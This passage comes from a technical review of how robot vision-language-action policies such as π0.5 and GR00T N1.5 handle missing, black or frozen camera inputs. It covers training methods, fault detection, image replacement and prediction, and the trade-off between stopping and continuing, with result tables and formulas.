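Here e_ij is the network's score for how relevant token j is to token i, and m_j is 0 if token j comes from a missing camera. Such a token gets no attention, so the pixels in the empty slot can't affect the action.

When a stream is missing, the network can at best average over what that stream might have shown. If training minimises squared error, the ideal action without an image v is

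$$\mathbb{E}[a^*\mid s,\ell]=\int \mathbb{E}[a^*\mid v,s,\ell]\;p(v\mid s,\ell)\,dv$$

*Knockout*, a paper on missing inputs in general, describes marginalisation, which averages predictions over the possible values of the missing input, and notes that computing this average is feasible only for small inputs. It also warns that filling in a guess instead can be inaccurate when the missing input is an image. Training with masks avoids the calculation because the network learns to approximate the average from examples.

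Suppose a cup stands 10 cm to the left of the hand in half the demonstrations and 10 cm to the right in the other half. If the only camera fails before the arm moves, a policy trained on squared error aims for the middle, where there is never a cup. A policy like π0.5, which can turn different random starting numbers into different movements, could move to one side and be right half the time. If the camera fails when the hand is already above the cup, the robot's state indicates where the cup is, and the average action is close to the correct one. Dropout can therefore teach the policy to use whatever the other streams reveal about the cup's position, but it can't recover the position if they reveal nothing.

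Recordings with the camera images masked probably make acting without vision look easier than it is. The demonstrator could see the cup, so the recorded hand positions still hint at where it is. Once a robot loses its camera, its own movements don't provide that hint.

### From a racing simulator to robot arms

*Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (Liu, Siravuru and colleagues, 2017) introduced Sensor Dropout for a car in a racing simulator. The policy received a laser scan, a camera image and a set of ten physical readings, such as speed and position relative to the centre of the track. These three inputs allow seven combinations with at least one working. The software chose each combination with equal probability, so each input was available four-sevenths of the time.

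Removing a large sensor also shrinks the total signal that reaches the next layer. Liu and colleagues compensated by multiplying the remaining features by

$$\alpha_c=\frac{\sum_i K_i}{\sum_i \delta_i K_i}$$

where K_i is the number of features from sensor i, and δ_i is 1 if that sensor is available and 0 if not. The camera supplied 87.9% of the features, so the others grew about eightfold when it was missing. A further training term penalised the policy when different sensor combinations led to different steering and acceleration.

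Without Sensor Dropout, performance fell dramatically when the image disappeared. Ordinary dropout, which switches off individual network units at random, didn't prevent this. With Sensor Dropout, the car could still drive when both the camera and the laser were blocked. The task made this easier, because the track had no other cars or obstacles and the physical readings included the car's position on it. *The Value of Sensory Information to a Robot* reports that sensor input is rarely critical in many commonly studied robot tasks, so a policy may survive the loss of a sensor only because the task didn't require it.

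Liu and colleagues measured reliance by comparing how strongly the policy's output responded to small changes in the physical and laser readings and in the image, expressed as a ratio where 1 means an equal response. Sensor Dropout lowered the ratio from 1.65 to 1.28 with one learning algorithm and from 1.46 to 1.17 with another. This suggests that the policy relied on its inputs more evenly, but responses to small changes don't show what happens when a sensor fails completely.

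The car learned by reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves through rewards for its own behaviour. It could therefore learn from the consequences of driving without a sensor, which a policy trained on masked recordings can't do. *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust* (Skand, Pandit and colleagues, 2025) also uses reinforcement learning, and was motivated by sensor failures such as those that make a walking robot fall. It reports that masking produced policies that handled failures in both proprioception and vision, without significantly increasing training time. Suh and colleagues report that Xu, Bauer and Song used camera dropout in 2025 to make a robot called RoboPanoptes more tolerant of lost sensors.

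A related method trains the network to reconstruct the missing signal. *From Faults to Features* applies it to car sensors and reports better predictions under simulated failures, including some not used in training. On a real car, the network replaced a physical sensor in the control loop.

### Missing views in kitchen tasks

Jiang and colleagues use missing-view training as the first stage of MINT, their remedy for lost cameras. They trained GR00T N1.5 and π0.5 for another 30,000 steps, with the following mix of inputs:

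| Available cameras | Probability |
|---|---|
| All | 0.60 |
| Scene cameras only | 0.17 |
| Wrist camera only | 0.17 |
| None | 0.06 |

In 70% of the episodes with a fault, the camera feed cut out permanently at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through. The other fault episodes had short gaps. When the robot is running, a second stage of MINT sometimes replaces the missing images with predicted ones.

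To separate the effects of the two stages, Jiang and colleagues also trained GR00T N1.5 on the same data for the same number of steps with every camera present. They tested this clean version with predicted images, and the missing-view version with and without predicted images. Each group of three numbers in the table gives the fraction of successes retained when the camera loss began at 30, 45 or 60% of completion time.

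| GR00T N1.5 version | Healthy | Scene cameras lost | Wrist camera lost | All vision lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.450 | 0.247 / 0.285 / 0.407 | 0.165 / 0.267 / 0.377 | 0.048 / 0.089 / 0.124 | 0.246 |
| Clean training, predicted images | 0.532 | 0.316 / 0.419 / 0.455 | 0.294 / 0.369 / 0.580 | 0.079 / 0.191 / 0.279 | 0.351 |
| Missing-view training only | 0.540 | 0.405 / 0.495 / 0.605 | 0.412 / 0.542 / 0.643 | 0.151 / 0.252 / 0.334 | 0.438 |
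| MINT (both stages) | 0.544 | 0.504 / 0.586 / 0.591 | 0.457 / 0.532 / 0.650 | 0.147 / 0.242 / 0.369 | 0.462 |

With all cameras working, success rose from 0.450 to 0.544 with MINT. Clean training alone reached 0.532, so most of the gain came from something other than training on partial views, which Jiang and colleagues suggest may have reduced the policy's dependence on superficial cues. Extra training is the obvious explanation, but the fine-tuned versions were also queried every eight steps, unlike the original, and the query interval alone can change success rates a great deal.

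The control supports missing-view training much more strongly when cameras fail. MINT and the clean version with predicted images differ only in whether views were missing during training, and MINT scores 0.111 higher (95% interval 0.087 to 0.133). The missing-view version scores 0.192 higher than the original model, but that gain includes the effects of extra training and the new query interval. A clean version without predicted images would show how much of the gain comes from those two changes. Extra training alone may help, since *The Value of Sensory Information to a Robot* reports that fully trained agents tolerate sensor loss better than those early in training.

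A policy that loses all vision early still usually fails, even after training on this exact fault. Missing-view training raised retained success from 0.048 to only 0.151. In most of these tasks, no other stream shows where the object is.

The results for π0.5 are more mixed. With both stages of MINT, its overall score rose from 0.257 to 0.349, and retained success after an early loss of the scene cameras rose from 0.340 to 0.497. After an early loss of the wrist camera, retained success changed from 0.165 to 0.156, with a 95% interval for the change of −0.068 to +0.044, so there is no sign of a benefit. When the wrist camera was lost at 45% of completion time, retained success rose from 0.219 to 0.274, which could also be due to chance.

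MINT lowered retained success on some groups of tasks. In pick-and-place, π0.5 retained 5.9% of its successes after an early wrist loss without MINT and 2.7% with it. On fixtures and navigation, retained success fell for two of the three wrist losses and two of the three scene losses, by at most 5.6 percentage points. Among well-sampled tasks, the largest decline was in opening a stand mixer. After an early wrist loss, the original π0.5 still succeeded in 22 of the 27 scenes it had solved, while the version with MINT succeeded in 14 of the 37 it had solved.

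MINT raised GR00T N1.5's retained success in pick-and-place from 0.163 to 0.423 after the same early loss of the wrist view, so missing information can't fully explain these failures. Something about π0.5 or its training kept it from using helpful information in the scene view. Jiang and colleagues didn't test the two stages separately on π0.5, so the predicted images could also have contributed to the declines.

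These tests closely matched the training. The camera loss began at a time within the range used in training, and the policy received the same marker for missing cameras.

### Dropping the stream with the most attention

MINT's mask probabilities are fixed in advance. Shikada and colleagues instead choose which stream to remove according to how much the policy seems to depend on it. Their method, Targeted Modality Dropout (TMD), estimates this from attention weights. If ᾱ_qk is the average attention from query q to token k over all layers and attention heads, the share of stream m is

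$$p_m=\frac{\sum_q\sum_{k\in m}\bar{\alpha}_{qk}}{\sum_q\sum_k\bar{\alpha}_{qk}}$$

At each training step, the software finds the stream with the largest share. At the next step, it removes that stream from a random subset of the training samples. The probability of removal starts at zero, reaches 60% after 60,000 of the 300,000 steps, and falls back to zero over the last 60,000. A second term in the training error rewards an even spread of attention:

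$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}-\lambda H(p),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_m p_m\log p_m$$

The entropy H is highest when the three streams (images, instruction and state) each get a third of the attention, and λ is 0.001.

The robot has two arms and three cameras. Its state input is motor currents, which reflect the load on each joint but don't directly measure its position, so without images the policy has no direct reading of where its arms are. In the vision-loss test, each action chunk had a 10% chance of being computed without any images. The table gives the number of successes out of five trials for each task.

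| Task | Ordinary training | Ordinary, vision loss | TMD | TMD, vision loss | Random dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand up a bottle | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Close a zipper | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a zipper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Put paper in a bin | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pull out a plug | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Total out of 30 | 14 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 4 |

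Under vision loss, TMD succeeded in 15 of 30 trials and ordinary training in 2. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but five trials per task are too few to establish the effect on any one task. For example, any apparent improvement in TMD's ability to pull out plugs when its cameras fail is presumably chance. Even with working cameras, TMD never grasped the zipper tab when closing the zipper, while ordinary training succeeded in three of five trials. Shikada and colleagues suggest that discouraging reliance on vision may make precise grasping harder, but they haven't tested this.

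The test simulated a fault the same way training masked inputs, by zeroing all of the image tokens. Each chunk had a 10% chance of lacking vision, and two in a row would both lack it only 1% of the time, so the policy usually got fresh images at its next query. The commands still jumped when a chunk computed without vision arrived. The jump averaged 3.1 times the normal change between chunks with ordinary training and 2.3 times with TMD.

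The policy trained with random dropout succeeded in only 4 of 30 trials, even with every input present. Shikada and colleagues didn't test it under vision loss. They take its failure as a sign that choosing the dominant stream matters, but they note that the random version also lacked the entropy term, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that choice.

The two selection methods also removed the streams at different rates. At the peak removal rate, random selection removed each stream from about 20% of the samples, while TMD removed images from about 31%, state from 27% and the instruction from only 3%. The random version saw more images than TMD did, so too little visual training is unlikely to have caused its failure. Losing the instruction far more often could have contributed, or the result could come from a single bad training run. Random removal isn't generally this harmful,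 since GR00T N1.5's success rate with all inputs working didn't fall after the missing-view training described above.

The entropy term may account for much of the effect. Before any dropout began, it had already brought the attention shares to 0.29 for the instruction, 0.37 for images and 0.34 for state, the same as at the end of training. With random dropout and no entropy term, the images' share ended at 0.95. But balanced attention doesn't guarantee that the policy relies on its inputs in a balanced way, and the network can change one without the other with little effect on the training error. The entropy term can add at most 0.0011 to that error, yet it was enough to even out the shares. Testing a policy with the entropy term and no dropout would show whether balanced attention itself protects against vision loss.

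### Training against many kinds of disturbance

In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained policies against a wider range of problems, 17 in all: five kinds of error in the robot's actions, six in its images, three changes to its surroundings and three to the instruction. The image errors are noise, dead pixels, motion blur, colour changes, rotation and shift. None of the 17 removes, blacks out or freezes a whole stream, and the joint readings stay correct.

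For disturbed inputs, RobustVLA trains the policy to give the same action as it would for the clean version. A selection rule concentrates on the disturbances that have done the most harm so far, while still trying the others occasionally. For errors in the actions, the software searches for the small change δ that most increases the training error, then trains on both the original and the changed actions:

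$$\min_\theta\left[\mathcal{L}(a^*)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\leq\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(a^*+\delta)\right]$$

Here ε limits the size of the change and λ sets the weight of the second term.

RobustVLA raised the average success rate across the 17 disturbances on LIBERO by 12.6 percentage points for π0 and 10.4 for OpenVLA. On a real arm with four kinds of disturbance, its success rate was 65.6 points higher than π0's when both had 25 demonstrations, and 30 points higher when both had 100.

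These gains don't show how the policy would perform with a failed camera. The training assumes that a disturbed input still contains enough information to determine the right action. This holds for a slightly rotated picture, but if the wrist camera's image goes black, the policy may lose its only clear view of the object.

Guo and colleagues' results also show that robustness to one disturbance may not extend to others. They tested BYOVLA, which replaces the parts of an image that distract the policy. It raised π0's success by 22.3 points with dead pixels, but by only 4.0 points on average across the image disturbances. It brought no improvement under non-visual disturbances.

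### Black frames as training data

Suh and colleagues directly tested whether training on one fault helps a policy handle another. They trained policies with black frames from one camera or both, then tested them with black and frozen images from each. In most versions, 20% of the training samples had one black image. When π0.5 was trained with black frames from both cameras, each camera's image was black in 10% of the samples, and the two were never black in the same sample.

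The table gives success rates in percent for policies with state input. The π0.5 figures come from one LIBERO suite, and the GR00T figures are averages over three suites.

| Policy and black frames in training | Both cameras working | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, none | 93.3 | 22.0 | 2.7 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| π0.5, scene 10% | 96.0 | 91.0 | 34.3 | 18.3 | 0.0 |
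| π0.5, scene 20% | 94.7 | 94.0 | 53.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| π0.5, wrist 20% | 93.3 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 73.3 | 30.0 |
| π0.5, either camera | 94.3 | 85.7 | 12.7 | 68.3 | 8.7 |
| GR00T, none | 98.7 | 51.6 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| GR00T, scene | 98.7 | 98.4 | 69.3 | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| GR00T, wrist | 98.4 | 42.2 | 1.1 | 94.4 | 2.2 |
| GR00T, either camera | 98.7 | 96.4 | 7.8 | 90.0 | 0.0 |

Training with black frames from one camera restored most of the success lost when that camera went black, without visibly reducing performance when both cameras worked. It didn't help when the other camera went black. The policies could evidently do the tasks with one camera in most cases, but hadn't learned to do so without black frames in training.

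Blackout training also raised success with frozen images, although it included none. For π0.5, scene-blackout training raised success with a frozen scene camera from 2.7% to an average of 53.0% over two training runs (45.3% and 60.7%). Wrist-blackout training raised success with a frozen wrist camera from 0 to 30.0%. Without state input (the hand's pose and finger positions), the frozen-wrist result stayed at zero, so this input seems necessary for that improvement.

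The effects on physical safety were uneven. The next table compares π0.5 before and after training with black frames from the camera that failed. The contact and disturbance measurements cover the first 105 steps of each episode.

| State input and fault | Success (%) | Unintended contact (% of steps) | Object disturbance (% of episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With state, scene frozen | 2.7 → 58.7 | 10.1 → 3.9 | 25.3 → 6.0 |
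| With state, wrist black | 21.3 → 74.7 | 1.2 → 2.2 | 2.0 → 1.3 |
| With state, wrist frozen | 0.0 → 28.7 | 12.0 → 9.5 | 23.3 → 9.3 |
| Without state, wrist black | 0.0 → 56.0 | 0.4 → 3.5 | 0.7 → 1.3 |
| Without state, wrist frozen | 0.7 → 0.0 | 5.9 → 10.0 | 11.3 → 9.3 |

Some of the extra contact under blackout probably comes from the robot moving more and attempting the task again. But in the last row, with a frozen wrist image and no state, training nearly doubled unintended contact and the policy still failed every time. It did reduce the share of steps with excessive joint speed from 2.9% to 0.4%.

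### Less reliance, or a response to black frames?

A policy could pass every blackout test by learning to use the other image whenever one is black. It would still act on a frozen image, which looks normal, so success with a frozen camera is a better test of whether training has reduced reliance on that camera.

By this test, scene-blackout training reduced reliance on the scene camera. GR00T's success with a frozen scene image rose from 9.3% to 69.3%, and π0.5 improved by a similar amount. The policies seem to have learned to follow the wrist view even when the scene image looked usable.

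Trained instead with black frames from either camera, GR00T succeeded in 96.4% of episodes with a black scene image but only 7.8% with a frozen one, slightly less than when trained without dropout. It had learned to handle black images but showed no sign of relying less on normal-looking ones. Having fewer black scene frames in training doesn't explain the difference, at least for π0.5. With black scene frames in 10% of training samples, π0.5 succeeded in 34.3% of episodes with a frozen scene camera, but adding black wrist frames in another 10% lowered this to 12.7%.

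A likely reason is that blacking out one camera during training makes the policy rely more on the other. When training includes both kinds of blackout, the two effects may largely cancel when both images look normal. The single-camera results fit this explanation, because training with wrist blackouts lowered GR00T's success with a frozen scene camera from 9.3% to 1.1%.

After training with wrist blackouts, GR00T still relied on its wrist camera almost as much as before. It succeeded in 94.4% of episodes when the wrist image was black, but in only 2.2% when it was frozen. GR00T had the scene view and the state in both cases, and the black-image result shows that they contained enough information for nearly every task. The failures with a frozen image therefore came from following the outdated picture.

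MINT and TMD have not been tested with a frozen camera. They were trained with masks to act when a stream is marked as missing or its tokens are zero, but a frozen camera causes neither condition unless other software detects the fault first.

Suh and colleagues also tested which part of π0.5 holds its response to a black scene image. They copied one component at a time from the network trained with black frames into a policy that had never seen them. Copying the vision-language component, which combines the images with the words and state, raised the success rate from 22.7% to 90.0%. Copying the image encoder raised it to 38.0%, and copying the action module raised it to 26.0%. So the response lies mainly in the vision-language component and less in the image encoder.

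Changing attention alone helped little. When Suh and colleagues adjusted the untrained policy's attention shares to match those of the trained one, success under scene blackout rose only from 22.0% to 26.7%. Directing more attention to the state lowered success, eventually to zero. These results come from a different network than TMD's, but they weaken the case that balanced attention made TMD robust.

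Training a policy on old images is the obvious way to prepare it for frozen ones. Suh and colleagues replaced one camera's image in 10% of samples with a frame from 4 to 32 steps earlier, keeping the current action as the target. After a short training run, success rose from 4% to 22% with a frozen scene camera and from 0% to 2% with a frozen wrist camera. These policies solved only about 40% of ordinary episodes. Adding a marker that identified the old image raised success with a frozen wrist camera to 10%, or five of 50 episodes. That increase from 2% to 10% could be due to chance.

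Suh and colleagues then gave similar training, with old images replacing some of the current ones, to a π0.5 policy that already succeeded in 98.7% of ordinary episodes. Success with a frozen scene camera rose from 0 to 7.3%, and success with a frozen wrist camera stayed at zero. Old images helped less than black ones had, though these runs were shorter and replaced fewer images. Old images may also do less to teach the policy to use the other camera. A slightly old scene image in a recording usually still shows the objects in the right places, so the policy can keep using it with little added error. A black image shows nothing, so the policy has to learn from the other camera.

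## Replacing a failed input while the robot runs

Even after training with black or old frames, most policies still failed when the wrist camera froze. Another approach leaves the trained policy unchanged and changes its input while the robot runs. The software must first detect that a stream has failed, then select a replacement input.

### Noticing the fault

A black frame is easy to detect. Suh and colleagues check whether every pixel is zero. They detect a freeze by checking whether an image exactly matches the one from the policy's previous query. π0.5 queries every five steps, so a frozen frame goes undetected for one query and affects about a quarter of a second of movement.

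Checking whether successive frames match exactly is a good test for a frozen camera in simulation, where a freeze repeats the frame perfectly. It could also work on a real robot, because sensor noise makes successive frames from a working camera differ slightly even when nothing moves. But it would miss an old frame that the software had compressed again or stamped with the current time, as well as a stream that arrives late but keeps changing.

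A more general test is whether the image has changed as much as the arm's movement implies. If a wrist camera with a focal length of f pixels moves sideways by Δ, an object at distance z should shift in the image by about

$$s=\frac{f\Delta}{z}$$

With a focal length f of 400 pixels, moving the wrist camera 2 cm shifts an object 30 cm away by 27 pixels in the image. A scene camera one metre from the arm would show the arm moving by only 8 pixels, with most of the picture unchanged. A frozen stream should therefore be easier to detect in the wrist view. The test can't work while the arm is still, because the expected shift is zero.

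A mismatch also doesn't show which stream is faulty. A still picture with changing joint readings could mean a frozen camera or a bad joint sensor. If the joint readings match a movement the policy commanded, the camera is more likely to be at fault.

*ActFovea* (2026) describes a safeguard for π0 that compares images with actions. When they don't match, the safeguard tries corrected versions of the observation and verifies them before letting the robot act on them for a limited time. If it can't recover a current view, it ends the attempt in a controlled failure.

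On LIBERO, ActFovea raised success from 49.3% to 90.3% when an overlay covered part of the image. Success rose by only 9.8 points when images arrived late and 7.0 points when the actions drifted. The gain may be smaller for late images because everything in them is out of date, while an overlay leaves the rest of the image current. ActFovea also preserved π0's performance when nothing was wrong, so false alarms don't seem to have caused many failures.

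### Warnings from inside the policy

A monitor can also look for signs of trouble in the policy's internal values. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of OpenVLA's image with a black rectangle. Success on five long LIBERO tasks fell from 57 to 17 episodes out of 100. At each step they recorded a vector **h** of activations from one layer and computed a warning score:

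$$r=\sigma\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\frac{\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{m}}{\mathbf{s}}+b\right)$$

Here **m** and **s** are the average and spread of each activation, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The values of **w** and b were fitted to make the score high shortly before a failure, such as a dropped object or a timeout.

In failed episodes with the rectangle, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.972 using the best of the three layers tested. A random step from the last 15 before a failure scored higher than a random earlier step 97.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Without refitting, the same monitor reached 0.689 in failed episodes with shifted images (camera jitter).

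These results overstate how well the monitor would work on new episodes, because the fitting and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The monitor also gave 3.32 warnings per episode with normal images. Some of these may have been correct, since OpenVLA failed 43 of its 100 normal episodes, but a robot that paused this often would be hard to use. One unexplained result is that a colour change caused no failures in 100 episodes, although the policy often failed with unaltered images.

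*SAFE* (2025) also predicts task failure, for OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, a version of π0. It uses conformal prediction, which sets the alarm threshold from earlier runs to control the error rate. Mahato and Ren point out that this guarantee may not hold when conditions change, and a sensor fault is such a change.

A warning that the task is failing could justify stopping the robot, but it doesn't identify which input to replace, because the task can fail even when every sensor is working. Losing a sensor also doesn't always harm the task. π0.5, for example, turned on the sink tap just as often after losing its scene cameras early.

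### An average image in place of a faulty one

The simplest replacement is the same for every scene. Suh and colleagues run many normal images from the faulty camera through the image encoder and average the resulting vectors separately at each position in the picture:

$$\mathbf{a}_{p}=\frac{\mathbf{e}_{p,1}+\mathbf{e}_{p,2}+\dots+\mathbf{e}_{p,N}}{N}$$

Here **e**_{p,i} is the encoder's vector for position p in the i-th normal image, and **a**_p is the average for that position. For π0.5, N was 2,550. When the detector described above finds a black or repeated frame, these averages, called mean embeddings, replace that camera's vectors, and the policy needs no retraining.

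The table gives successes out of 150 for π0.5 with state input, before and after replacement, by when the fault began.

| Fault | At the start | Random time | Around the grasp | While holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene black | 34 → 97 | 67 → 111 | 91 → 115 | 132 → 124 |
| Scene frozen | 9 → 102 | 15 → 108 | 11 → 115 | 47 → 125 |
| Wrist black | 35 → 36 | 59 → 49 | 115 → 76 | 130 → 100 |
| Wrist frozen | 0 → 39 | 0 → 51 | 103 → 71 | 112 → 107 |

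When the scene camera was black from the start, replacing its image with the average frame raised success from 22.7% to 64.7%. The average frame contains no information about the current scene, so π0.5's reaction to a black image must have caused much of the original loss. The average does show the typical layout, because its frames came from the same suite of tasks, so it might help less if the objects were somewhere new.

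Replacement hurt performance when the wrist camera failed around the grasp. A wrist image frozen at that moment is still nearly accurate, while the average that replaces it probably blends views of open and closed fingers. The results also depend on the model. GR00T succeeded more often with replacement when the scene camera froze, but less often when it went black.

Suh and colleagues also tried hiding a frozen image's tokens from π0.5, after telling the software which camera had failed. When the wrist camera froze, hiding its tokens only from the action module left success at zero in all three versions of the model they tested. The vision-language component still received the old image and could pass its content on through other tokens. When the scene camera froze, hiding its tokens from both components raised success from 1.3% to 47.3% in the released model, but gave no comparable gain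 in the two versions the team had trained.

### Bolder but no better informed

Replacing a black scene-camera image with the average image also made π0.5 disturb other objects more often. When the camera was black from the start, the share of episodes with a disturbance in the first 105 steps rose from 6.7% (10 episodes) to 13.3% (20 episodes). Suh and colleagues suggest that the policy treats the average as a valid view. A black image limits the damage by suppressing movement, while a more normal-looking input may restore movement without showing where anything is.

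A policy can move more without disturbing more objects. After training with black scene frames, π0.5 succeeded in 95.3% of episodes under the same fault and disturbed objects in only 2.7%, down from 5.3% before that training. It had learned to act on the wrist view. Substituting the average image makes the policy without this training more active, but the policy still hasn't learned which remaining input to use.

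When the wrist camera's image was black from the start, replacing it added one success in 150 episodes, while the share of steps with unintended contact rose by 2.1 percentage points (95% interval 0.9 to 3.5).

Replacing frozen images with the average had the opposite effect, reducing disturbance by 15.3 percentage points for the scene camera and 16.0 for the wrist camera when the fault began at the start. The average removes the false information in the old picture.

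### Repairing a damaged picture

When only part of an image is damaged, software can try to reconstruct the rest. Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, trained a separate network, the Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT), to turn damaged images back into clean ones. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pixel}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}}+0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{realism}}$$

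The first two terms compare the repaired image with the original. The third penalises repairs that a second network can distinguish from real images.

The table gives success rates in percent without and with CRT. SmolVLA is a smaller VLA, and Meta-World is another simulated benchmark.

| Damage | π0.5, long LIBERO tasks | SmolVLA, long LIBERO tasks | SmolVLA, Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 → 89 | 43 → 33 | 58 → 47 |
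| Black square in the centre | 65 → 89 | 16 → 11 | 33 → 41 |
| Random noise | 87 → 79 | 13 → 4 | 28 → 35 |
| Black lines over half the image | 2 → 87 | 0 → 3 | 21 → 32 |
| Black lines over a fifth | 62 → 89 | 1 → 15 | 20 → 41 |
| Water drops | 68 → 87 | 11 → 15 | 40 → 43 |

CRT nearly restored π0.5's normal performance for every kind of damage except noise. With noise, success fell from 87% to 79%, although the paper lists noise among the recoveries. SmolVLA improved less and lost 10 or 11 points on undamaged images. CRT processes every frame, which takes 10 to 50 milliseconds. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest running it only when a detector finds damage, which would avoid the loss on undamaged images.

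CRT can fill in black lines from the visible pixels between them, but a black square hides everything behind it. CRT's training images came from one successful run of each of the ten LIBERO tasks in the test, so it may have filled the square with a layout from those runs. If someone moved the hidden object, CRT might paint a realistic object in the wrong place, and the robot would reach for it. Testing CRT with moved objects would show whether this happens. CRT also has no obvious way to help with a frozen frame, which is out of date but has no visible damage.

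### Borrowing from past demonstrations

A robot can also estimate a missing camera view from similar recorded demonstrations. In *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning*, Ismkhan and Bouchahcia (2026) represent each demonstration with three vectors, one for each of two cameras and one for the instruction. When a camera is missing, their system finds demonstrations whose other two vectors match the current episode and blends those demonstrations' vectors for the missing camera. It then uses all three vectors to select a demonstration and replays its recorded actions.

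Across three LIBERO suites, the system succeeded in 54 to 73% of episodes without the scene camera and 44 to 71% without the wrist camera. None of the five comparison methods exceeded 30% in any of these tests.

The robot replays the actions open loop, without taking new observations after the start, so it can't correct a missed grasp and a later camera failure has no effect. On LIBERO's object suite, PredVLA succeeded in about 78% of episodes with no sensor feedback, compared with 68 to 73% for retrieval. The retrieval results may therefore be due more to LIBERO's predictable layouts than to the reconstructed view. A test with both cameras working would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

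### Predicting the missing view

A policy like π0.5 keeps no record of what a camera showed before it failed. The prediction stage of MINT, by Jiang and colleagues, uses the camera's last real images to estimate what it would show now. For scene cameras, it also uses the robot's commands. Unlike an average image, these predictions can therefore give the policy information about the particular scene.

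For lost scene cameras, MINT uses a world model, a network that predicts future images from past ones and the robot's actions. Suppose a task takes 300 steps and both scene cameras fail at step 90:

1. MAIL-Bench queries the policy at once, as in all its fault tests, and the world model starts from the last real images.
2. At each query, eight steps apart, the world model predicts both scene views and the wrist view. It uses its own earlier predictions, the previous real wrist image, the latest commands and the instruction.
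3. The software compares the predicted wrist view with the real one. It also checks that the images are changing by a plausible amount and that the world model's inputs resemble its training data.
4. If the checks pass, the policy receives the predicted scene views with the real wrist image and state. It never receives the predicted wrist view.
5. If a check fails, the software marks both scene cameras as missing for the rest of the episode, and the policy falls back on its training with missing views.

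The rule for withdrawing a prediction is

$$c_q=c_{q-1}\,\rho_q$$

where ρ_q is 1 if every check passes at query q and 0 otherwise. Once c_q reaches zero, it stays there. This is a sensible precaution, because the world model builds on its own earlier images and one bad prediction can corrupt those that follow.

MINT also withdraws the prediction after eight rounds, or 64 steps, even if every check has passed. In the example, the policy has predicted views until step 154 and none after that. The world model ran an average of 7.35 times per scene-loss test for GR00T N1.5 and 7.72 times for π0.5. These averages are close to the limit of eight, so the other checks can't have stopped many predictions early. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well those checks catch bad images. A matching wrist view also can't confirm the position of an object that the wrist camera doesn't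 show.

When the wrist camera fails, MINT estimates how each part of the picture moved between the last two frames and warps the image to continue that motion. It uses the same method when all cameras fail. MINT stops using the warped wrist image if the estimate becomes unreliable, or if the robot moves more than 15 cm or rotates more than 0.70 radians (40 degrees). It begins these checks only after 64 steps, so the policy can act on a poor image for just over three seconds.

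The next table gives the change in retained success when GR00T N1.5, already trained with missing views, also receives predicted images.

| Cameras lost | At 30% of completion time | At 45% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene cameras | +0.099 | +0.091 | −0.014 |
| Wrist camera | +0.045 | −0.010 | +0.007 |
| All cameras | −0.004 | −0.010 | +0.035 |

For an early scene loss, Jiang and colleagues report a gain of 0.105, which differs from the table's figure because they average over three groups of tasks and the table averages over the 18 tasks. Prediction added nothing after a late scene loss. They suggest that the gain shrinks with later losses because less of the task remains. Prediction also had little effect when all cameras failed. It raised the overall score by 0.024 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.044), compared with 0.111 for missing-view training.

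Each round of world-model prediction takes about 40 times as much computation as a GR00T N1.5 query, and the world model needs another 9.2 GiB of graphics memory. MINT still ran in real time on an AgiBot G2 robot. In one episode, the robot lost its scene camera at step 50, then put a cube in a drawer and closed the drawer. Over ten trials per task and condition, GR00T N1.5 did better with MINT than without it in every missing-camera condition. These gains include the benefit of missing-view training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prediction.

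The simulated tests don't measure fault detection, because MAIL-Bench flags each lost camera. Its score also doesn't count contact or disturbance. A predicted image looks more like a real view than an average does, and the arm could move just as boldly when the prediction is wrong.

### Stopping or slowing down

A robot can also stop instead of using a replacement input. When the safeguard in *ActFovea* received frozen observations, every test episode ended in a timely, controlled failure. The robot completed none of those tasks but had no unprotected failures.

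How many successful episodes are lost by stopping the robot depends on when the fault begins. π0.5 failed all 150 episodes when the wrist image was frozen from the start, so stopping would have lost none. When the wrist image was black while the gripper held the object, π0.5 succeeded in 130 of 150 episodes without any replacement input, and stopping would have prevented those successes.

A simple rule compares the value of finishing the task, V, with the cost of disturbing an object, C. If the robot succeeds with probability p and disturbs something with probability q, continuing is better than stopping when

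$$pV>qC$$

When the scene camera is black from the start and an average image replaces its output, the probability of success is p = 0.647 and the probability of a disturbance is q = 0.133. Continuing is worthwhile if the harm from a disturbance is less than 4.9 times the value of the task. This limit falls to 3.4 times if the black image is left in place, because the average image raised success proportionally more than it raised disturbance. With working cameras, the limit is about 70 times. Nudging a plastic bowl may be acceptable at these odds, but hitting a person's hand is not. The calculation leaves out drops, strong forces and anything after the first 105 steps.

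The safe way to stop the arm also depends on what it is doing. If it is carrying a cup, the fingers should stay closed. A robot with its hand in a closing door may need to back away rather than pause.

Slowing the robot down is a compromise that these experiments largely did not test. If nothing else in the scene moves, a frozen image becomes less accurate only as the robot moves. At half speed, the software has twice as long to detect the fault before the arm travels the same distance. But a working camera's image also changes less between queries when the robot moves slowly, which makes a freeze harder to detect. If people or objects are moving nearby, the frozen image goes out of date however slowly the arm moves.
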